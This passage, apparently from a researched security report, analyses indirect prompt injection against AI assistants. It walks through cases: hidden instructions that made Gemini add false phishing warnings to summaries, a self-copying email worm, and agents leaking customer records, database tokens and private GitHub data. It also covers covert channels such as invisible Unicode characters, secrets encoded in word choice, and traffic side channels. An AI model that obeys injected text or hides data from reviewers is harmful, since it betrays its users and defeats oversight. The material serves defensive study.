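Outsiders can't search private email for injected text as they can search the web, so the best public figures on prevalence come from web pages. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. Google's researchers searched the archive for phrases common in known injections. Most of the initial matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

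Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context, or to recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. One of the data-theft injections was evidently a site author's experiment.

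The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the absolute increase is unknown. The study also excluded most social media and any site behind a login, and a search for familiar phrases will miss injected text that reads like ordinary prose. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's study along with ten live web injections reported by Forcepoint, but those cases don't show how common such injections are. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale, and expected attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

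Attacks through web pages are only partly comparable to attacks through email. An attacker can email a chosen person, whose assistant may read the message automatically, whereas a web page attack depends on an assistant visiting the page. But a web page does not have to pass a mail filter.

### Attempts and successful thefts

In July 2025, 0DIN published a method for planting a false security warning in Gemini's email summaries. Google said it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method, according to Startup Daily and Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Google's statement covered only that method at that time, so it is compatible with Barracuda's report, later that month, of malicious prompts in emails, and with the cases from October 2026, in which neither Mascellino nor Trent identifies Gmail's summaries as the target. The 2026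 cases show that criminals now send real companies instructions meant for AI assistants, which was much less clear in 2025.

There is far less evidence that these attempts succeed. A filter's records show that somebody sent an email, but not whether an assistant obeyed it or whether the attacker then received a secret or a payment. Neither Mascellino nor Trent reports either outcome for a real recipient. The two campaigns they describe in most detail also used attachments, so neither is an example of data theft by an email containing only text.

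A lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because the people best placed to notice a theft would often have no record of it. If an employee reads a false warning in a summary and gives a login code to a stranger over the phone, the mail filter logs an ordinary delivery and the assistant logs an ordinary summary. The company may later discover that someone used the code, but it can trace the theft to the email only if it kept the summary and someone compares it with the email.

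## Answers that persuade the user to give up a password or code

An assistant that cannot send anything can still tell its user what to do, and a user who believes a false answer may give the attacker a password or code. The best-known demonstration targeted Gemini's email summaries in July 2025.

### The Gemini email summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that an outside researcher submitted to Mozilla's 0DIN programme. The researcher showed that an email could make Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office products, add a false security warning to its summary. Figueroa divides the attack into five steps:

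1. **Craft.** The attacker writes an email and adds an instruction in white or zero-size text. The instruction imitates a message from an administrator and contains the warning that Gemini should repeat.
2. **Send.** The email travels through the normal channels, with no link or attachment for a filter to check.
3. **Trigger.** The recipient opens the email, sees only the harmless text, and clicks "Summarize this email".
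4. **Execution.** Gemini reads the HTML source, including the hidden instruction, and adds the warning to the end of its summary.
5. **Phish.** The recipient takes the warning for a notice from Google and follows it.

In the demonstration, the warning told the recipient that their Gmail password was no longer safe and gave them a phone number and a reference code to quote. A recipient who checked the email would not find the warning there, which might make it seem even more likely to have come from Google.

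Figueroa attributes the result partly to the administrator label, which he says Gemini treats as a higher-priority instruction. His post reports no success rate and no test without the label, so it shows that the attack was possible but not that his explanation is right. Forcepoint's forged thread later misled a different model without such a label.

0DIN rated the social impact as moderate. An attacker could reach many people through bulk spam, but the attack worked only if the user asked for a summary and then made the call. Automatic summaries make the first action unnecessary.

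### Google's response and later changes

Google had described its defences four weeks before the 0DIN post, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Google used classifiers to look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and added reminders for the model to ignore them. Gemini also removed suspicious links, refused to load external images, asked for confirmation before some risky actions, and notified users when it had blocked something.

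The classifiers and reminders could have stopped Gemini from writing the false warning. Once Gemini had written it, the measures for links and actions were of little use. A phone number is not a link, and the confirmation step covers actions Gemini takes, such as deleting a calendar event, whereas the user makes the call, probably on another device.

After the post, Google spokesperson Ross Richendrfer told IT Brew's *In summary* that the company was hardening its models through simulated attacks. Google also told Fox News that it was deploying updated safeguards. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google also said it removes suspicious links from summaries, which would not have affected the phone number.

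On 15 July, five days after the post, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive showed IT Brew screenshots of the technique still working. However, Gemini's summary in his screenshots began, "This email includes a hidden warning in the signature." The summary included both the attacker's message and the fact that it was hidden in the email, which would give an attentive reader a good reason not to call.

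Google has since changed how it updates these defences. According to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), the company generates variants of each new attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence. For urgent threats, it can add simple pattern-matching rules, which take effect faster than retraining. According to Google's help page, Gemini may now warn the user, leave a malicious message out of its answer, or decline to answer.

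Gavish reports that attacks succeed less often but gives no figures, and describes prompt injection as a continuing problem that Google does not expect to solve permanently. Google also says it reproduces publicly disclosed attacks to test its products, so the email from July 2025 has probably stopped working. This testing is much weaker evidence that an email with different wording would fail.

### The phone number as the outbound channel

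The false summary contained nothing confidential. The attacker had supplied the warning, the phone number and the reference code, so information had moved only from the attacker to the user.

The assistant's answer persuades the user to call the phone number, and the call carries the information to the attacker. In the scenario that Startup Daily describes, the victim discloses their password on the call and may fall for further manipulation. Because the password is spoken, the company's email and web filters cannot stop it.

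A phone call can also leak more than a link or image that the assistant creates, because those can contain only what is in the assistant's context. An employee on the phone can read out anything they know or can look up, including a password that has never appeared in an email. The attack therefore works even if the assistant can read only one message at a time. Of Willison's three conditions for data theft, the assistant needs only exposure to untrusted content, because the employee supplies the private data and the external communication.

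This kind of theft works well for login codes, which usually expire within minutes, because the attacker is on the phone and ready to enter the code. Suppose the attacker already has the accounts employee's password from an old data breach. During the call, the attacker tries to log in, and the service sends the employee a six-digit code. The attacker asks for the code to "confirm" the employee's identity. The employee has just read that the account is in danger, so the code's arrival seems to support the story. A passkey would prevent this version of the attack because the employee would have no code to read out.

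### Other routes that need no clickable link

The employee can also give up a secret by typing a web address or replying to an email. The table compares these two methods with typing a password into the assistant's own chat window.

| Route | What the employee does | What the attacker receives | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Calls the number and answers questions | Anything the employee says | Phone record |
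| Typed address | Enters the address in a browser and fills in a form | Whatever the employee enters | Browser history or web log |
| Email reply | Writes or approves a reply to the attacker | Whatever the reply contains | Copy in the sent folder |
| Chat window | Types the password into the assistant | Nothing, unless another channel exists | Chat history |

Ten months before the 0DIN post, Martin and Yeung (2024) of the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack that used a plain-text web address in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. They sent an email with white text instructing Gemini to warn the user of a compromised password when asked about a trip to Cancún, and to tell the user to reset it at a web address. They wrote the address in a form that Gmail would not turn into a link. Google closed their report as "Won't Fix (Intended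 Behavior)".

Typing an address takes more effort than clicking a link, and a lookalike address can fail when the user has to type it. The address in this demonstration imitated Google's, with zeros in place of the letter o. A user who did not notice the zeros and typed the familiar name would have reached the real Google instead of the attacker's site.

A reply is easier, because the attacker's email already has a return address. The injected text could make the assistant write in its summary that the supplier needs the employee to confirm the bank details on file. If the employee replies with the details, the company's own mail system delivers them to the attacker. But this leaves a copy of the reply, and a filter on outgoing mail may catch it.

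An assistant that drafts replies can make this mistake easier to make. A draft could include details from elsewhere in the mailbox, and an employee who skimmed it might send them without meaning to. The attacker then relies more on the employee's inattention than on their trust.

### Passwords typed into the chat

The injected text might instead make the assistant ask the employee for the password, perhaps to "verify" the account. If the employee types it, the password goes to the company that runs the assistant and enters the conversation's context. The attacker only wrote an email and has no access to the company's systems or the conversation.

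The attacker needs another channel to collect the password. The assistant might put the password in a link's address or send it with a messaging tool, or the employee might share the conversation. In the Bing Chat experiment by Greshake and colleagues, the channel was a link the user had to follow. If the app blocks such links and the assistant has no way to send data, the request for a password is alarming but doesn't get the password to the attacker.

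The password can still be at risk after that answer. It may stay in the context for the rest of the conversation, so a second malicious document could cause the assistant to use it later. An employee who has typed a password into a chat should change it even if an investigator finds no sign that it leaked.

### Whether people comply

Estimating how many people would call the number is much harder. Three recent experiments tested how people respond to a malicious or compromised AI system, but none showed people a false warning in an email summary and counted the calls.

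The largest study is the randomised trial by Zhan and colleagues. The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions, and assigned 40 to 45 people to each chatbot. One set of instructions produced ordinary chatbots. The other three told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information, to give useful help before asking, or to offer sympathy and share stories about other people's experiences. The researchers built these chatbots to extract data, so the trial did not involve injected text or summaries.

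In King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), all three malicious approaches collected significantly more information than the ordinary chatbot, up to 12.5 times more. Only 6% of people given the comparison form filled in every item, although they were promised a more personalised chat. Over 80% of participants with a malicious chatbot responded to every request for information.

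Those responses were not always honest. Zhan and colleagues confirmed false answers from 40 participants by comparing what they told the chatbot with their records on the recruitment site, or by spotting answers that were obviously made up. Thirty-three of them had talked to one of the two chatbots that asked openly or offered help first, and only four to the sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbot collected less information than the other two malicious designs, but participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. A false warning in a summary leaves little room to build that kind of rapport, but the person who answers the user's call has much more.

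In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an employee whose assistant has been hit by prompt injection. They had 303 people each do three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection. Each participant saw one of three kinds of safety notice. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk.

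| Safety notice | Noticed a risk | Correctly described the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Alert that interrupted suspicious output | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The low figures probably count tasks, not people, since the paper also lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. The paper describes three groups of about 100, but its results tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60, and this inconsistency makes the comparison between the notices less reliable.

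Even so, most participants missed most of the attacks. But someone who fails to notice that an agent ranked the wrong job candidate first might still hesitate to read a login code to a stranger. In the email scenario, the compromised agent sent private information and deleted the evidence by itself, so it did not have to persuade the participant to reveal anything. The interrupting alert raised the share who noticed from 9.3% to only 15%.

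Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the system more afterward, and some said the alerts made them feel safer. A false security warning like the one in the Gemini case imitates such alerts and might also increase users' trust, although Li and colleagues did not test that.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would follow a chatbot's bad security advice. They asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with the chatbot's help. It gave good advice for the first three tasks and bad advice for the last two, such as using a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The researchers had trained the chatbot to give bad advice, so again the cause was not an injected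 email.

Participants were most sceptical of advice that contradicted what they already knew, such as the advice on encryption and screen locks. They tended to accept the antivirus advice because its justification matched their own beliefs. People may believe a warning about a stolen password for the same reason, since real companies send such warnings. However, the study is very small, and its participants had strong reasons to comply. They had been told to use the chatbot's advice, they had no internet access to check it, and the laptop was not theirs.

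### Whether users trust an assistant more than an email

Many accounts of the Gemini case assume that a warning in a summary is more persuasive than the same warning in an email. Fox News says users are more likely to trust a warning in a summary because the summaries are part of Google Workspace, but it cites no measurement. Li and colleagues argue that people are suspicious of unsolicited email but tend to trust an agent they have given a task. This is plausible, but their experiment had no group that received the same deception by email.

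The study did measure trust in AI agents by itself. Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants reported moderate to high trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly. During the tasks, people with low trust in the agent's answers noticed a risk 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for people with higher trust. Trust may make people less watchful, but spotting a strange answer could also make them trust the agent less.

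Zhan and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the question either, since it compared chatbots with each other and with a form. Its results even suggest that trust is not always necessary, because the chatbots that openly asked for information collected far more than the ordinary one, although participants trusted them less.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether people trust a false warning more when it comes from an assistant. Researchers could show one group the warning in an email and another group the same warning in an assistant's summary of an email, then count how many people in each group call a harmless test number. Until someone does this, the extra trust in assistants is a reasonable guess, and its size is unknown.

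### The objection that this is ordinary phishing

Criminals sent false password warnings long before AI assistants existed. If the theft depends on the user believing a lie and making a phone call, one could reasonably call it phishing and leave it to staff training. Google took a similar position after the security company FireTail reported in 2025 that hidden characters could carry instructions to Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it would not make users safer.

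Google's earlier bounty criteria for AI products reflect the same idea, excluding harm that was "already possible with other tools" (Google, 2023). The examples were of people misusing an AI product themselves, such as by asking it to find flaws in open-source software, so the rule fits an attack on someone else's assistant less well.

FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, disagreed, arguing in Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* that removing a social-engineering risk does make users safer. The same article reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked FireTail's attack by cleaning the input, which suggests that a vendor could defend against it. FireTail also warned that Gemini could become an "autonomous data extraction tool" for people who connect it to their inbox. However, the demonstration described in Android Authority's *Google says it won't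 fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) only made Gemini recommend a malicious shopping site. It therefore supports the concern about misleading answers better than the concern about automatic data theft.

An injected summary differs from an ordinary phishing email in ways that matter to a defender, even if both end with the same phone call to a criminal. With an ordinary phishing email, the employee can check the sender's address, and the company's filter can read the fake warning that the employee will see. An injected summary shows the warning under the assistant's name, without the attacker's address beside it. Staff training usually teaches people to be suspicious of strangers' emails, and the summary doesn't look like one. Responsibility also differs, because the maker of an assistant can try to stop it from repeating strangers' lies as its own, while nobody can stop strangers from writing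 them.

Google now pays for some flaws whose main result is social engineering, though its maximum reward for them is lower than for data exfiltration. The bounty programme it launched in October 2025 lists "phishing enablement" separately from exfiltration, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the maximum rewards as $5,000 for phishing enablement and $15,000 for exfiltration of sensitive data. The difference is sensible if phishing needs a user's cooperation and exfiltration may not.

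### An estimate for the accounts department

A rough calculation shows which steps matter most. Suppose an attacker sends the false security warning, hidden in an email about an invoice, to accounts employees at many companies. The expected number of calls is

calls = N × s × o × c

where N is the number of emails that reach an inbox, s the share that an assistant summarises, o the share of those summaries that include the false warning, and c the share of people who see the warning and call.

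| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reach an inbox (N) | 10,000 | Invented |
| Emails summarised (s) | 30% | Invented |
| Injections obeyed (o) | 3.4% | Borrowed from a test of AI agents |
| People who call (c) | 5% | Invented |

The value of o comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition. Two kinds of injected text each succeeded 3.4% of the time, and one of them was a direct command to override the rules. The attacks targeted agents that could use tools, so the rate for summaries may be quite different.

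With these values, assistants summarise 3,000 of the emails, 102 summaries contain the warning, and about five people call. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

- **Unprotected summariser.** If every injection works, as in Forcepoint's laboratory test, the attacker can expect 150 calls.
- **Automatic summaries.** If the app summarises every email without being asked, the figure is 17.
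- **More cautious users.** If only 1% of people who see the warning call, the figure is about one.

Not every caller will give up a code, so the number of thefts would be lower in each case.

The same method can test the ordinary-phishing objection. If the attacker puts the warning in plain view in the email, all 10,000 emails arrive and 80% of recipients read them, the injected version produces more calls only if people are more than about 78 times as likely to act on the summary as on the email (0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.034)). If a filter stops nine in ten of the plain emails but none of the injected ones, the required ratio falls to about eight. If the summariser is unprotected and filters treat both versions alike, the ratio is 2.7.

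On these assumptions, a criminal sending bulk email to users of a well-defended assistant would do better with ordinary phishing than with injection. Injection becomes more attractive when the filter is strong and the assistant is weak. A criminal can also use both, as in the campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026. Adding a hidden instruction to a phishing email takes almost no effort, so it may be worth doing even if assistants rarely obey the instruction.

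## Answers the attacker can read or observe

If an assistant sends its answer to the attacker, or posts it where the attacker can read it, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone. The text of the answer contains the secret, so the attack doesn't need a link or an image.

In the simplest case, the attacker is the person chatting with the assistant. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes an agent that the security company built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making AI agents without writing code. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the agent booked travel and had access to invented customer records. The researchers typed a prompt injection directly into the chat, and the agent disclosed several customers' records, including credit card details. An outsider can get a similar result by email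 if an agent answers the company's mail.

### Automatic email replies

Researchers studied this risk early in the history of email assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an assistant that replied to incoming messages without asking its user. It stored all the user's correspondence, retrieved the emails most relevant to each new message, and gave them to the model as context for the reply. The attack had four steps:

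1. The attacker sends an email containing injected text, and the assistant stores it.
2. Someone else later writes to the user, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine ones.
3. The model follows the injected text. It copies that text into its reply and adds email addresses and phone numbers from the other messages.
4. The reply goes to the second person. If that person uses a similar assistant, it stores the injected text too, and the process can repeat.

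The copying makes the attack a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. In step 4, the personal data goes to another correspondent, not to the attacker. The attacker could collect some of it by writing to the user again, because the assistant answers anyone who writes to the user.

The first version of the study used 50 emails from one researcher's account and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. When the assistant retrieved only five or ten emails per reply, the injected text worked every time it reached the model, but it reached the model for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. Retrieving more emails brought the text into the context more often, but the models then copied it less reliably. With 20 to 30 emails in Gemini's context, the worm spread once in every two to five messages.

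A revised version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. It also notes that the study shows such a worm is feasible but does not document one on public email systems. Cohen and colleagues ran all their tests in a laboratory, on an application they had written. An assistant that only drafts replies would stop the spread unless the user sent the draft.

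The researchers also built a filter to stop the worm from spreading. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. The filter may not stop an attacker who only wants data from one mailbox, because that attack doesn't need text that copies itself.

### A customer-service agent that emailed its records

In early 2025 the security company Zenity attacked an agent that had a public mailbox and access to customer records. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes it as a simplified replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had used to promote the product. Every new email to the mailbox triggered the agent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story*. The agent looked up the customer's account in a file and forwarded the request to the responsible employee. It could also query the company's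 Salesforce database for details about the customer. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Zenity connected the agent to a Salesforce sandbox for the test.

The researchers extracted data from the agent with three emails, and no employee clicked or approved anything. The first email contained injected text that made the agent reply with the names of its data sources and tools. The second requested a file by name, and the agent sent them the whole file. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. The third explained which tool to use, and the agent sent them dozens of complete customer records in one message.

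Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. The original attack emails no longer work. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's testing suggests it consists mainly of classifiers that recognise injected text. Zenity warned that differently worded emails could still succeed.

Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses a general distrust of security researchers' reports but calls Zenity's sobering. Later events also support Zenity's warning. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from agents built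 with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

The McKinsey-style agent only needed to forward requests inside the company, so a rule against writing to outside addresses would have stopped the theft. An agent that answers customers can't have such a rule, because the attacker may be one of those customers. Its developers have to limit which records it can read for each customer, or what it may include in a reply. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, although this count doesn't show how many could be attacked in the same way.

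### Support tickets

A support ticket can carry both the injected text and the stolen data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) discusses a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. The demonstration connected Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, to Supabase, a database service. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving language models access to outside tools.

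In the demonstration, the attacker files a support ticket as an ordinary customer. A developer then asks the agent to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's text, opens a private table of integration tokens (credentials that connect the company's systems to other services), and adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens. Supabase can restrict which database rows each user may see, but the agent's account is exempt from those restrictions.

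In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but accepted that the risk is real. The company had already wrapped database results in warnings telling the model not to follow any instructions the results contained, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and it now advises developers never to connect an agent to a database with real customer data.

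Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which its current documentation recommends enabling by default. In this mode, the agent can't write to the database, so it can't leak the tokens through the ticket. The injected text could still make the agent display the tokens in the developer's window, but the attacker can't see that window.

The same kind of attack can start with an email. Zenity showed that malicious tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, could make a connected Cursor agent collect credentials and send them to the attacker. Some companies' email systems automatically create Jira tickets from incoming messages, and Zenity found hundreds of such systems, according to SecurityWeek. An outsider's email could therefore reach a developer's agent even if the developer never opened it.

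### Public posts about code

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, an agent's output can become visible to everyone. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue. The project's owner may also have private projects, and an agent connected to the owner's account may be able to read both kinds.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack with a public Pac-Man game and several private projects in a test account. The researchers put a prompt injection in an issue on the game, then acted as the owner and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, fetched information from the private projects, and published it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read on the game's public page. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

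Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Even a careful user might find the request hard to judge, because publishing a pull request is a normal task for a coding agent. The user would have to read the pull request's full text and recognise the private details in it.

The researchers argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, since its software was working as designed. They proposed letting an agent access only one project per session. In August 2025, GitHub instead began scanning what agents send to public projects and, by default, blocking any call that contains a recognisable secret, such as an access token (GitHub, 2025). GitHub acknowledges that this check will not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have missed everything in Invariant Labs' demonstration,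 because a salary or a travel plan looks like ordinary text.

The Supabase, GitHub and Zenity cases are all demonstrations on test data. They are strong evidence that the channels work, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

### What agents disclose during banking tasks

Demonstrations like these also don't show which kinds of data a model will give away. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues tested this with a fictitious banking assistant in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). They ran six models on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for measuring prompt injection. During each task, injected text contained an instruction to email some of the user's personal data to the attacker.

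Across all requests, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% for Llama 4, an open model from Meta. The success rate depended heavily on whether the attacker asked for a password.

| Data requested | Result |
|---|---|
| Other personal data, no password | 93% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4 |
| Password alone | No success against any model except Llama 4 |
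| Password and one other item | Password leaked in 18.75% of tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.5% with Llama 4, and never with the other four |
| Password and two other items | Several more models leaked the password at least once |

Adding other items to a password request raised the success rate sharply, partly because an attack counted as a success if any requested item leaked, even if the model sent only the account balance and withheld the password. The password figures in the table come from a separate count and are much lower. With 16 tasks, 18.75% is three leaks and 12.5% is two. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password when the attacker asked for one other item but not for two, which suggests that chance played a part.

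Models seem to have learned to treat passwords as sensitive, and Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern for other highly sensitive data. This gives little protection to information that looks routine, such as an address or an account balance. In an accounts department, a supplier's payment terms might also look routine.

The researchers also added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack succeeded in about 15% of cases, and more often when the user's own task involved account information or authorisation. Two defences that had stopped every attack in the original 16 tasks failed to do so in the larger set: a classifier that looks for injected text, and repeating the user's request after each tool call. A defence that stops every attack in a small test may therefore fail on more varied tasks.

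In this study, the assistant leaks data through a tool call that sends an email to an address the attacker supplies, so the results don't apply to assistants that can only write text. The models are also well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Invisible characters that the user copies

An assistant that cannot send anything may still leak data in text that its user sends. Suppose the accounts employee asks the assistant for a short reply to a supplier, then emails the draft. Even if the employee has read every visible word, the draft could contain the login code in Unicode Tag characters, the same invisible characters that attackers use to hide instructions in incoming mail.

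Rehberger reports that language models can write these characters as well as read them. In the Copilot attack that Microsoft fixed in July 2024, the invisible data was inside a link, so the user had to click it. Without a link, the data could still leak if the employee copied the assistant's draft into a reply to the supplier. If the supplier is really the attacker, it would receive a polite reply and decode the hidden part. The data could also leak if the employee pasted the draft into a support ticket or a public comment.

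This route works only if every program that handles the text leaves the Tag characters intact. The assistant's app, the clipboard, the mail program or the website may remove them. The user must also send the text somewhere the attacker can read it. An app can close the route fairly easily by deleting Tag characters from answers, since few ordinary business texts need them.

Assistants that run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, have a related problem. Terminals interpret certain non-printing sequences, called escape codes, as instructions to change colours or move the cursor. Rehberger describes how a model under an attacker's influence can write escape codes that leak data or place text on the user's clipboard. Developers can prevent this by displaying the codes as visible symbols, so the terminal doesn't execute them.

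### Secrets in the choice of words

An assistant's visible wording can carry a hidden message even after invisible characters are removed. Suppose an assistant writes public replies to customers and can open each one in four equally natural ways. If injected text makes the choice of opening depend on a secret, an attacker who knows what each opening stands for can learn something from every reply, and a human reviewer would see only harmless greetings.

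Information theory measures how much. If a secret has N equally likely values, it holds log₂ N bits. A free choice among k phrasings carries log₂ k bits, so the number of answers needed is

n = log₂ N / log₂ k, rounded up

A choice among four phrasings carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The table applies this to several secrets.

| Secret | Possible values | Bits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
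| Six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 10 |
| Eight-digit bank account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 14 |
| Random 12-character password from 94 symbols | About 4.8 × 10²³ | 78.7 | 40 |

Ten answers are enough for the login code because ten choices with four options each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, slightly more than the number of possible codes. A long answer could contain several such choices, so the attacker would need fewer answers. The attacker could also stop after five answers and guess among the remaining 1,000 or so codes, although most login services block an account long before that many guesses.

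These numbers describe a theoretical capacity that would be hard to reach in practice. The secret and the injected text must both be in the context for every reply, but many assistants start each conversation afresh. The model must also convert the secret into the right phrasing every time. If it gets each choice right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right in about 60% of attempts, and all 40 for the password in only 13%. The attacker could repeat choices to correct errors, but would then need more answers.

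A login code would probably expire before an attacker saw ten suitable public replies, so an account number or a long-lived password is a better target. The attacker needs to hide the secret in the wording mainly when a company inspects what its assistant publishes. If nobody checks the replies, the attacker can make the assistant write the secret openly.

### Encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper may learn something about an answer without seeing any of its words. Internet traffic between a user and an assistant is normally encrypted with a standard called TLS. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can't read the content but can see the size of each packet of data and when it arrives. TLS hides content but preserves size:

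size(encrypted data) = size(original data) + a constant

Many assistants send an answer one or a few tokens at a time while the model is still writing it. The size and timing of the packets therefore reveal roughly how long each piece of text is and how quickly the model produced it. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Developers can disguise these lengths by adding random padding.

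*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing also reveal the topic of a user's question. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering.

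They scored the classifiers on a scale that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged). The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. But nearly half of the collected conversations were about money laundering, which made the task much easier than real surveillance.

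The researchers therefore estimated the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. But for several models, precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier is set to catch half of the targets. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the set, would produce exactly that figure. A projected precision of 100% may therefore only mean that there were no false alarms in a fairly small test. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting the projections conservatively, although they expect attackers with more data to do better.

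They then tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and difficult to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece of text | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft's own account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the padded version as no longer a practical risk, although these reductions look small. The study's other results partly support this. An unpadded version of the same model scored 93.4% in the main test. In the projection with 10,000 other conversations, only 2.3% of the conversations flagged for that version would be on the topic if the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the targets. If the eavesdropper tried to catch only a twentieth, the projection again shows no false alarms, so some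 risk may remain from a patient eavesdropper.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not respond. Microsoft advises worried users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that sends the whole answer at once.

Some traffic attacks can go beyond detecting one topic and identify a user's prompt from a short list. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study in which eavesdroppers tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. They exploited four techniques that speed up a model's writing, and succeeded more than 75% of the time with each. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy for one technique fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. Real users can ask anything, which makes identifying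 their prompts harder.

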